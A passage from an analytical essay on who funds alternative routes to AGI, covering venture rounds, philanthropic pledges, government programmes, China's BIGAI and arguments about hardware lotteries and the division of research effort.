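| Within deep learning | AMI Labs: Nvidia, Samsung, Jeff Bezos, venture firms | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | Open-ended | Investors own shares | No results announced yet |
| Within deep learning | Ineffable Intelligence: Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google, British government | $1.1 billion | April 2026 | Open-ended | Investors own shares | Unclear |
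| Within deep learning | World Labs: Nvidia, AMD, Autodesk, venture firms | $1.23 billion | 2024 to February 2026 | Until sale to AMD in November 2026 | Investors owned shares | Promises accessible open models |
| Hybrids | Unreasonable Labs: private investors | $13.5 million | March 2026 | Open-ended | Investors own shares | Sells its platform |
| Hybrids | Teams in a neurosymbolic programme: DARPA | Unclear | From 2022 | Several years | Military uses | Varies by team |
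| Outside deep learning | Thousand Brains Project: Gates Foundation | $2.69 million | May 2024 | 24 months | Uses in global health | Open code, patents free to use |
| Undecided or mixed | Astera's AGI division: Jed McCaleb's institute | Over $1 billion | February 2026 | Ten years | No need to raise money, make a profit or publish | Open-science policy |
| Undecided or mixed | Astera's neuroscience division | Over $600 million | December 2025 | Ten years | Work closely with the AGI division | Shared outside journals |
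| Undecided or mixed | Flourish: Jeff Bezos, GV, Lux Capital | $500 million | June 2026 | Open-ended | Investors own shares | Unclear |
| Undecided or mixed | Flapping Airplanes: GV, Sequoia, Index | $180 million | Early 2026 | Open-ended | Investors own shares | Unclear |
| Undecided or mixed | Cheaper AI hardware: Britain's ARIA | £42 million at first | 2024 | Several years | Chosen by a programme director | Varies by team |
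| Undecided or mixed | Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT: US National Science Foundation | $25 million for the first five years | 2013 | Twelve years, to 2025 | Research, teaching and outreach | Academic papers |

### What investors are buying

AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised its money. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the new cash, so if the whole round went into new shares, the investors received about 23% of the company. LeCun has warned them not to expect much soon, and Observer quotes him saying of the planned uses in industry, robotics and health care that "it's not going to happen next year". Cathay Capital, which co-led the round, also calls the ambition long-term in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*. But a venture fund typically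 has to repay its own investors within about ten years, so even patient funds need something to sell by the mid-2030s.

The round was the largest first funding, or "seed", that a European startup had ever raised. Seven weeks later, on 27 April, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence broke the record by raising $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Muvija M of Reuters. The government-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, which is less than 2% of the round but more than seven times what the Gates Foundation gave the Thousand Brains Project.

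LeCun's route began as an internal project at Meta. According to Observer, Meta shifted its focus to catching up with its competitors, and LeCun realised he could raise enough money elsewhere. Investors replaced Meta's support within months.

The same few investors have backed several of these companies. Nvidia invested in AMI, Ineffable and World Labs, and can sell chips to whichever of them succeeds. Google invested in Ineffable, and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet, invested in Flourish and Flapping Airplanes. Some of the money behind the alternatives comes from the companies that profit most from scaling, presumably as a hedge.

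The sale of World Labs shows how such investors can do well without AGI. The company had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, including $230 million in 2024, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. On 28 September AMD announced that it would buy the company for about $8.2 billion in shares. When the purchase closed on 13 November, AMD issued 14,978,322 new shares, worth nearly $8.0 billion at that day's price, Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports. The agreement had set the number of shares by AMD's average price over the previous ten trading days, so a small fall in the price would explain the difference.

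The $8 billion AMD paid for World Labs went to the company's shareholders and isn't a research budget, so adding it to the money behind world models counts the same company twice. AMD said it wanted "deeper insight into how workloads are evolving", meaning what kinds of computation its future chips will have to handle. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, also points to AMD's rivalry with Nvidia in robots and self-driving cars. These are good commercial reasons to buy a world-model company, even for a buyer who doubts that world models lead to general intelligence. The size of the investment is therefore weak evidence of how likely investors think world models are to lead there.

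World Labs' team will continue its research inside AMD and says it remains committed to "widely accessible open models", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. The team will now have to compete with AMD's other projects for money.

Investors have also backed people who talk of replacing more of the standard methods. Flapping Airplanes wants models that learn from far less data, and says this might mean "weird, new ideas" and possibly giving up gradient descent. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company says people learn 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficiently than models, which is ten times the psychologist Michael Frank's estimate for language. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for Core Automation, which aims for models that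 need a hundredth of the data and keep learning while in use. Flourish takes inspiration from the brain and mainly wants to save power. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company hopes to cut energy use more than tenfold, and that Bezos supplied about a fifth of its $500 million.

None of these companies has yet shown which parts of deep learning it will drop. A startup that begins by questioning gradient descent may well end up using it to train a better network, especially if its investors want a product.

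### Two very different gifts

Jed McCaleb's Astera Institute has made by far the largest philanthropic pledge in the table. When it hired Dileep George in February 2026, McCaleb promised over $1 billion for the AGI work over the coming decade. Two months earlier, Astera had pledged more than $600 million over the same period to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects (Astera 2025). The larger sum may or may not include the smaller, so the total could be from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

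Tsao's team intends to record brain activity on a large scale, across many sights and behaviours, and look for basic units that the brain combines according to rules, as a language combines words. It would then test the theory by writing patterns of activity into the brain and checking whether they produce the predicted perception. George's division will work on agents that can adapt as their surroundings change, identify which of many actions earned a rare reward, and store memories in a hierarchy for easy retrieval. McCaleb hopes each group's results will suggest experiments to the other.

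Astera says its researchers don't have to raise funds, earn a profit or publish. They measure progress on tasks that people currently do much better than AI. The number of such tasks has been shrinking quickly, and ARC-AGI-3, a good example in the spring of 2026, no longer was by the autumn. Astera also promises to share results, data, code and methods as they come. Its neuroscience group will do so only outside traditional journals, to make itself publish faster and describe more of what it tried. It will be easier to judge how well this promise fits with letting researchers choose not to publish once George's group has something to report.

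Astera mostly spends its money on its own teams. It gives grants but also hires staff, signs contracts, runs competitions and invests in companies (McCaleb and Chou, 2026, *Sharpening Astera's focus*). Each division runs somewhat like a startup, under a leader with the authority of a chief executive, and McCaleb himself heads the neuroscience and AGI side. Outsiders can apply for a residency, but Astera is narrowing it towards ideas it already has expertise in. Relying on its own teams should let Astera move quickly and stick with an idea for years. It also means that a few people decide how to spend the billion, based on their judgement about one family of ideas, and somebody working on Monty or Hyperon can't count on getting any of it.

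Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, or over $3 million for each of the roughly 30 researchers George hopes to have, with much of it presumably going to computing. Difficulty finding the right people is more likely to hold the group back than lack of money.

The Thousand Brains Project has received far less money. The Gates Foundation's *Thousand Brains Project* (2024) records a grant of $2,690,496 over 24 months. When Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta turned the project into a separate non-profit in January 2025, the project had eight full-time employees, including its director, Viviane Clay. The grant comes to roughly $170,000 a year for each of them, before any spending on equipment. Hawkins also funds the project, but the amount isn't public.

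The grant came from the foundation's global health division, for affordable uses of the technology in low- and middle-income countries "and beyond". This may partly explain why the team has worked so much on ultrasound, where a system that guides the probe could make up for a lack of trained operators. The condition has probably done no harm, since ultrasound is a good test of Monty anyway. The project is more open than any other in the table. Numenta released its code for anyone to use, including commercially, and promised not to enforce its patents against people working on the approach.

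The grant's 24 months ended in May 2026. In April, the Thousand Brains Project welcomed a new software engineer and had already hired a video editor, so it evidently has other support. Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026) reports that it also has charitable status. The project has set up a "Solutions Incubator" to encourage volunteers to build applications.

A second grant of about the same size could plausibly pay for the next step in finding out whether Monty works, which is the test against specialised robot vision. More money wouldn't yet help Monty much with language or mathematics, where the obstacle is a gap in the theory.

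### Governments

Public agencies have less to spend than the investors, but they don't need a product. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced in 2018 that it would put more than $2 billion into AI Next, a campaign covering new and existing programmes. One result was Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which began in 2022 and pays teams to combine trained networks with symbolic reasoning. DARPA's aim is autonomous military systems whose behaviour engineers can vouch for, such as a drone that maps a crowded city, rather than AGI. The programme's cost is harder to determine than the size of a venture round because DARPA splits the money among contracts with universities and companies.

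Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) comes closer to making neglect an official criterion for funding. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* describes the fields it funds as "critically important but underexplored". One of them, Nature-Inspired Computation, is based on the view that AI needs other ways to scale because of its energy use and limited data. It includes programmes on cheaper computing and on machines that can smell. Programme directors choose the projects and manage them as a portfolio. The computing programme, which ARIA launched with £42 million, aims to make AI hardware about a thousand times cheaper. If it succeeds, companies that train very large networks may benefit most, so it is doubtful whether this counts as funding for an alternative. ARIA's work on robot dexterity and locomotion, in a separate field, bears more directly on the physical skills that LLMs lack.

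The best-known American programme joining brain science and AI, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, has ended after twelve years of National Science Foundation support. Its final "no-cost extension", which gave it more time to spend its existing grant but no new money, ran out in 2025, according to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President*. The foundation normally limits centres of this kind to ten years, so the programme ended on schedule and not because of a judgement about the research.

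Some of that community continues within MIT's Quest for Intelligence. Its Scaling Inference team wants to build AI from probabilistic programs, the kind of explicit model that Brenden Lake's letter-drawing system used, and to match human intelligence with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning. This is one of the few attempts outside deep learning to compete on scale, and it is part of a university programme that also has to pay for studies of infants, language and the visual system.

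*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an article in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter* by a former manager of a US government brain-mapping programme, argues that such work needs a new kind of funder. It cites the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, for which three separate funders happened to pay for the imaging, the tools and the analysis. The article calls for a private institute that starts with at least $1 billion, and suggests perhaps $100 million for each major goal, such as recording a whole brain cell by cell. Astera's plan is much like this one. However, much of the budget would go on measuring brains, and it is uncertain how much that would help anyone build an AI system.

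### The balance between the groups

Within deep learning, AMI, Ineffable and World Labs alone have raised about $3.4 billion since 2024. The total for hybrids, which includes Unreasonable Labs' $13.5 million, is misleadingly low because the large laboratories pay for many of the most successful hybrids themselves, including the systems that write proofs in Lean, and don't publish what those cost.

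The clearest case in the table of funding outside deep learning is the Gates grant of $2.7 million. By comparison, $3.4 billion is about 1,250 times as much. VERSES AI, the maker of AXIOM, has closed its AI operations.

Another $2.3 billion or so belongs to Astera, Flourish and Flapping Airplanes, and the comparison depends heavily on how they use it. If they end up training networks by gradient descent with a few ideas from the brain, the routes that leave deep learning entirely have almost no funding. If George's group builds something different, those routes have a backer with about $100 million a year, though it would fund only the approach it prefers. Astera holds about 70% of the $2.3 billion, so funding for all the routes outside deep learning could depend on its technical choices.

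### One part in seven thousand

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion, roughly 7,400 times Astera's $100 million a year.

The figure is a poor measure of research spending, since much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses. A chip bought in 2026 will work for several years, so charging its whole price to one year exaggerates the annual cost. Researchers' salaries, however, mostly don't count as capital spending. The same data centres can train world models or agents that learn from experience, and Google DeepMind has used Alphabet's for both.

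A fairer comparison is with what one laboratory spends on research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (October 2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Astera has about a fiftieth of that, and OpenAI probably spends much more now. Although a laboratory with a seven-thousandth of OpenAI's budget could hardly be taken seriously as a competitor, one with a fiftieth can do serious work.

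Even a funding ratio of one to fifty doesn't show that Astera's work is neglected in the sense that matters most to a funder, since an extra dollar might still do more good at OpenAI. But it does mean Astera can't succeed by running the same kind of experiment at the same scale. For the money to pay off, George's ideas have to work with far less computation, as he says he expects.

### Counting papers and people

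Spending figures are a poor measure of university research, because much of the work there on less fashionable methods is done by people whose salaries aren't included in any AI budget. Counting papers is one way around this.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) sorted AI papers into topics by the words in their abstracts and measured the diversity of the mix, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly across topics and when the topics have less in common. It found that diversity had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with company authors were less diverse but more influential than those from universities, and the companies specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computation. The paper came out about two years before ChatGPT, so the trend it found can't be a reaction to LLMs. It is evidence that the field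 was already concentrating on deep learning, but weak evidence about the field today.

In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. But lists of large or notable models favour methods that need scale, and Monty would never appear in one, however well it did. The lists are therefore better evidence of who can afford to scale than of who is doing original work.

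The vocabulary study described earlier is the best evidence on the later mix of research, and it found that computer science papers grew more alike after 2022. Counts for particular routes are rougher. *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2025) searched for work on hybrids from 2020 to 2024 and began with 1,428 papers, of which 167 met its criteria. By comparison, the NeurIPS conference alone accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Explicit work on hybrids is therefore a small part of the field, but the search missed work that joins a language model to a checker or code interpreter without using the neuro-symbolic label. It would miss many of the most successful hybrids of 2026 for the same reason.

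Nobody outside the large laboratories can measure the research they do but don't publish. George worked at Google DeepMind on agents with memory and planning before moving to Astera, which suggests that research close to Astera's was already under way there. Tworek says he left OpenAI because this sort of fundamental research was no longer a priority, and LeCun says much the same about Meta. Both men were well placed to know, but each was also raising money for a company that is easier to justify funding if the large laboratories have stopped doing such research. A group of fifty people inside one of those laboratories, with enough computing for their work, could easily cost more in a year than the Gates Foundation's whole grant for Monty, and none of these figures would include it.

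## Does China fund a wider range of routes?

The table of funders leaves out China. Some American analysts believe that China is researching more routes to general intelligence than the United States is. The fullest argument for this is *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In it, Hannas, Chang and colleagues argue that companies' enthusiasm for LLMs has overshadowed other research in the West, while the Chinese government backs both LLMs and several alternatives. They warn that Western developers may struggle to switch to another approach if LLMs fall short, and recommend that the US government support a mixture of approaches to general AI and follow Chinese research more closely.

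### What CSET's evidence covers

Hannas and colleagues collected government announcements, academic papers and public statements by leading Chinese scientists. The scientists doubt that LLMs alone will lead to general AI, but they disagree about what to do instead.

Some Chinese researchers want to start from something other than LLMs. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares China's achievements in LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a general system from spiking networks, whose units send pulses at particular moments, as nerve cells do. Others want to add to LLMs. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thought that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but that models would also have to act in the world. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu,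 wanted to combine LLMs with physical principles and knowledge graphs. Many people in American laboratories hold views like Tang's and Zhang's, so these statements are weak evidence that the two countries differ.

Hannas and colleagues searched for academic papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mention both general AI and LLMs. They found 78, dropped 15 as off-topic, reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on LLMs' weaknesses. These examples show such work exists, but not how common it is, and Hannas and colleagues didn't run the same search on American papers. Judging by the titles, six of the 24 are about adapting, prompting or using existing pretrained models. Another six have Zhu as an author, and only three concern spiking or brain-inspired networks.

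The official documents show the same tendency. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan with five items on general AI. Four cover large models, and the fifth calls for "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

### Raising an agent on little data

Zhu has the most developed alternative. He spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles, partly funded by DARPA and other US defence agencies, before moving to China in 2020 (Hannas, Chang and Chou, *Wuhan's AI Development*, 2025). So the US government once funded some of the work behind this route. BIGAI recruited about 30 leading scientists who had studied at top American and British universities, according to CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*.

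Zhu describes LLMs as "big data, small task", because they train on trillions of words to do one simple task, predicting the next word. He wants the reverse, "small data, big task", in which an agent learns from little data but has to cope with whatever happens around it.

His main example is Tong Tong, a simulated child. According to Zhu's account in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, its world began as a tabletop with toys, where it learned to pick things up and stack them. The team then added a room to move about in, a flat with a washing machine, a simulated family with a younger brother, and a kindergarten. Since March 2026 it has also had a town, which, according to 世界新聞網's *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果* (2026), covers 12 square kilometres and contains more than 2,000 kinds of objects that Tong Tong can use, along with other agents it can talk to.

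Zhu's framework for such agents, CUV, has three parts. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers abilities such as seeing, speaking and moving, and V is a system of values that motivates the agent. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, uses a monkey as an example of how these parts produce behaviour. Hunger gives the monkey the goal of getting bananas, without anyone telling it to look for food. From its understanding of cause and effect, it knows it can't jump two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree.

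Designers could write some of an agent's values in beforehand, such as a high value on human safety, and people could adjust others by giving feedback as they interact with it. Peng and colleagues expect these adjustments to take few interactions, because the agent would start with the same basic dimensions of value as people, from survival up to the good of the group. An agent with such values might prefer tidiness whatever it was doing, whereas values in reinforcement learning, as they describe them, estimate future reward in a particular task. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since Sutton's agents would also pursue one reward throughout their lives, and someone else would have to choose it too.

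### How BIGAI would measure progress

Peng and colleagues propose a test that generates its own tasks. They define a task as a pair of sets of situations:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}

s is a situation, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. A feature might be how full a cup is, or where somebody believes the cup to be. Filling the cup means getting from any situation in which it is empty to any in which it is full. The software makes new tasks by combining features differently. An invented scene with only 20 on-off features has about a million situations and a trillion pairs of starting and ending situations, though most pairs would make pointless tasks.

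Examiners would give the agent a level from one to five for each of five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and for its values. They would test its values without setting it a goal. For example, they might leave a cup near the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it to safety.

This is a sensible way to test initiative, but it can't show where the initiative comes from. A robot with a language model might move the cup because many people have written about broken cups. Peng and colleagues also argue that no finite number of tasks makes a system general, since adding one more task never makes a system general. But they accept that examiners can only try a finite sample, so their test has the same limit as the benchmarks they criticise.

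The paper is a proposal and reports no scores. In an interview with Zhu for Tencent's technology news service, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), the journalist reports that some of Tong Tong's abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old by the team's own measure. This result is hard to interpret because the same group builds both the agent and the test. But the proposed design includes an adapter that supplies abilities a model lacks, so BIGAI could put an LLM agent in the same town and publish both sets of scores.

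### Demonstrations in 2026

At Tong Tong's relaunch in March, its developers asked it to find the owner of a lost cat, and it walked through the town questioning other agents. BIGAI's engineers say it replans when objects move and decides for itself which of several jobs matters most. In August the institute showed a robot, Tong Xiaoyu, that runs the same architecture. China Science Daily reported that the robot presented slides, answered questions when visitors interrupted, and then resumed where it had left off. Neither account includes a success rate or a comparison with another system, and commercial chatbots already handle interruptions well.

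Some of BIGAI's most concrete results don't follow "small data, big task". A second robot at the August event, which imitates facial expressions, learned from a large collection of videos of human faces. OmniXtreme, which the institute released in March, lets humanoid robots perform backflips and martial-arts kicks with a single controller. According to the Beijing government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026), the controller learns in two stages and succeeds at a high rate on real robots. OmniXtreme is useful engineering, but it is the kind of trained robot policy that companies elsewhere are building, and it doesn't test whether values can drive an agent.

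### Wuhan as a place to learn

Hannas, Chang and Chou describe a larger experiment in Wuhan, in central China, where two groups work in the same development zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a general AI platform in 2021 to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. Peking University set up a second institute in 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". Hannas, Chang and Chou believe that both groups expect their systems to become more intelligent by dealing with real activity, and that the government will extend the scheme to other cities if it succeeds.

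The simulator is a virtual society that runs on data about individuals, groups and public services. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it would help officials monitor population flows and give early warning of problems. A BIGAI researcher said in March 2025 that it simulated millions of people. The learning therefore takes place mostly in a simulated city that uses data from the real one.

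Wuhan's project is also not a clear alternative to deep learning. The first group's main system, Zidong Taichu, is a large multimodal model with a reported 100 billion parameters. AgentSociety, a similar simulator from Tsinghua University that CSET takes as a sign that the project is going national, uses language models to simulate its citizens. The figures for Wuhan's progress, such as the 300 companies its AI computing centre had served by September 2024, measure the use of AI there and don't show that any system learned something general from the city.

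### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's national plan for 2026–2030, adopted in March 2026, encourages innovation in multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and in swarm intelligence. The same sentence includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

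The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. CSET's translators chose that meaning in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with Zhu, reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not a copy of human thinking. Qian thinks the 2026 plan does mean AGI, because it treats general-purpose large models as a separate track. That seems right, but the commitment is slight. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and Qian adds that it is missing from the executive summary. The sentence that follows it in the plan promotes large models. Qian suspects that officials support embodied AI mainly because they need robots to make up for a shrinking workforce.

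### What Chinese laboratories build

CSET accepts in its Wuhan study that large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment. Neither study gives figures for how the money is divided between routes, the evidence that a claim about funding most needs.

Other signs suggest that LLMs dominate. Beijing alone has 254 registered LLMs, according to 오마이뉴스's *질의응답까지 포럼을 이끈 AI 에이전트 '통통 3.0'*. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, describe it as the largest open model in the world. Tang Jie, one of the doubters CSET quoted, told Zhipu's staff in July 2026 to put AGI ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* lists Zhipu's priorities as long tasks, teams of agents, models that train themselves through self-play, and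 security. American laboratories are also working on these.

Much of China's embodied AI also relies on deep learning. Qian describes vision-language-action models from Alibaba, Ant Group and several startups, and world models at ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese scientists seem more inclined than those in Silicon Valley to think that AGI needs a body, and local governments have paid for centres where hundreds of robots practise. This difference in emphasis could matter for physical skill, but it doesn't change the learning method.

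People in the Chinese industry describe it as cautious. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that people in China "still prefer to work on safer problems". For example, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said Chinese teams will quickly master pretraining because others have shown it works, but hesitate over continual learning because nobody knows how to do it. Zhu told 晓静 that investors back only projects they can package and sell quickly, while original research that needs five or ten years struggles to find support. If Zhu, China's most prominent advocate of an alternative to deep learning, is right, private investors there neglect such work much as Jed McCaleb says they do in the US.

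### Why the critics might say it anyway

Chinese scientists and officials may favour alternatives to deep learning for reasons that have little to do with which route will work. American export controls have made chips scarce in China, and Qian argues that this encourages theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive and China's factories and robots are an advantage. Scarcity can also lead to good ideas by rewarding methods that need less computation. So far, though, the best-known response to the shortage has been DeepSeek's work on making LLMs cheaper.

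Zhu also has an interest in promoting his institute, BIGAI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he described scaling as a story that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington tell to draw the world's capital to America, and called for China to develop its own account of AGI. That argument supports funding a Chinese alternative, and BIGAI is the obvious candidate. He also said that LLMs match statistical patterns and can't truly reason, a year after general language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As Hannas and colleagues themselves point out, the government has a motive too, because an agent with built-in values might be easier to keep in line with Communist Party policy than an LLM. None of this proves the critics wrong, but agreement among many senior people is weaker evidence when they have something to gain.

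CSET's advice to the US government doesn't depend entirely on China, since a government might reasonably fund alternatives in case LLMs fall short, whatever its rivals do. Investors have also widened the range of approaches in the West since January 2025 by backing LeCun's and Silver's companies. But Hannas and colleagues add urgency by comparing the situation to solar panels, a market China came to dominate after its government invested early. Solar panels already worked by then, and the investment made them better and cheaper. Nobody has yet shown that Zhu's agents or a simulated Wuhan lead to general intelligence, so state money for them would go toward finding out whether they can. Modest grants for several competing groups, with tests run by outsiders, would suit that purpose better than a national push behind one of them.

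## Why might a field put too much into one method, or be right to?

A researcher who made an overlooked method work would win far more credit than the hundredth person to improve a popular one. So if researchers are neglecting good routes to AGI, something must be keeping them away. Critics usually blame the available tools and the rewards researchers compete for.

### Ideas that suit the chips

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some ideas win because they suit the computers and software of their day, whether or not they are better than their rivals. For decades, the available computers did not suit neural networks. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by thousands of weights and adds up the results, an operation called matrix multiplication. The ordinary processors of the 1980s fetched numbers from memory through a single channel and handled one instruction at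 a time, so training a network with many layers was impractically slow.

Graphics chips (GPUs), which companies developed for films and video games, apply one simple instruction to many numbers at once. In the 2000s researchers found that this suited neural networks well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

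Transformers suit these chips especially well because attention compares every word in a passage with every other in a few large matrix multiplications. Graph neural networks pass information only along chosen links, which makes the calculation irregular. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a transformer is a graph network in which every node is linked to every other, but ordinary graph networks train orders of magnitude more slowly on current hardware.

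Software strengthens the effect. Nvidia's programming tools have so many libraries that GPUs remain the default even where rival chips match or beat their specifications, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) argues that engineers keep speeding up a few large, inflexible routines, which makes unusual ideas harder to try. Hooker cites their example of the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but performs very poorly on GPUs.

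A company could build a chip for a different method, but Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The chip pays for itself only if people keep using the method for more than three years, so designers choose methods that already have customers.

These arguments explain how a field could miss a good idea, but they don't show that it has. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) says the hardware lottery determined which designs were cheap and convenient enough to dominate, but didn't prove that the others were superior. Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history with different chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating on methods that suit the hardware can also speed up progress. Hardware may hold Monty back, but it can't explain why Monty has no way to learn a language.

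### Unequal tuning

A popular method also benefits from years of small improvements in how people train it. Image recognition gives the clearest evidence of how much this matters.

For most of the 2010s, the standard tool for recognising images was the convolutional network (ConvNet), which slides small filters across a picture. Then *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that a vision transformer needed two to four times less computation than a ResNet, a common kind of ConvNet, to reach the same accuracy. Much of the field switched to transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary ResNet the way people were training transformers, for longer and with a newer optimiser and more heavily altered copies of the images. Its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the network's design. After they also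 copied some of the transformer's structure, but not attention, it reached 81.4%, slightly better than the transformer they were imitating.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, repeated the comparison with far more data. Their ConvNet scored 90.3% after 110,000 core-hours of training on Google's AI chips. Its best-known rival, a large vision transformer, had scored 90.2%, and they estimated that training it would take 120,000 core-hours. They note that many earlier papers had compared transformers with weak, dated ConvNets.

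Something similar happened with text. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced read a sequence one item at a time, with each step waiting for the one before, which leaves a GPU mostly idle. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removed this dependence from the internal gates of two recurrent designs, one from 1997 and one from 2014. The simplified networks could train in parallel and rivalled modern models on a range of tasks.

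A method can therefore look obsolete because people have stopped working on it. Large laboratories worked on ConvNets for a decade, so neglect is presumably a bigger handicap for AXIOM and Monty, which have a handful of developers each. But Smith and colleagues conclude that once a network has a sensible design, computation and data matter most. If so, the field lost little by moving from ConvNets to transformers. It is unclear how far this applies to methods that don't use gradient descent.

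Small experiments can also make a new design look better than it is. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 language models in ten designs, with between about 15 million and 40 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 57.1 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 56.9 for the plain transformer. At the largest size it scored 78.3 against 81.5, although it used more computation. Another design got worse as it grew. The plain transformer wasn't always the best at a given size, but it gained most from extra computation. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) gives this as a reason why most LLMs keep fairly standard designs.

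Tay and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of hours, so the speed of the chips doesn't explain the transformer's advantage. Tuning might explain some of it, since every design got the same optimiser and number of training steps. Even so, this is good evidence that the transformer's dominance is partly deserved.

### How many people should work on the less likely idea?

A field can crowd onto one method even if its tools don't favor that method, because each researcher makes a sensible choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asks how a ruler who could assign every scientist to a task would divide them up, and thinks the ruler would often want a few working on the theory that looks worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that continents couldn't move, but geology benefited because Alexander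 du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift.

Kitcher's simplest formula makes a method's chance of success rise quickly with the first people who join, and then level off. In an invented case, 100 researchers choose between methods A and B, and n people working on either give it these chances:

P_A(n) = 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

P_B(n) = 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20))

A's chance of success can't exceed 60% and B's can't exceed 30%, however many people work on them. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B).

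| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A works | Chance B works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.593 | 0.118 | 0.641 |
| 72 | 28 | 0.584 | 0.226 | 0.678 |
| 62 | 38 | 0.573 | 0.255 | 0.682 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.551 | 0.275 | 0.674 |

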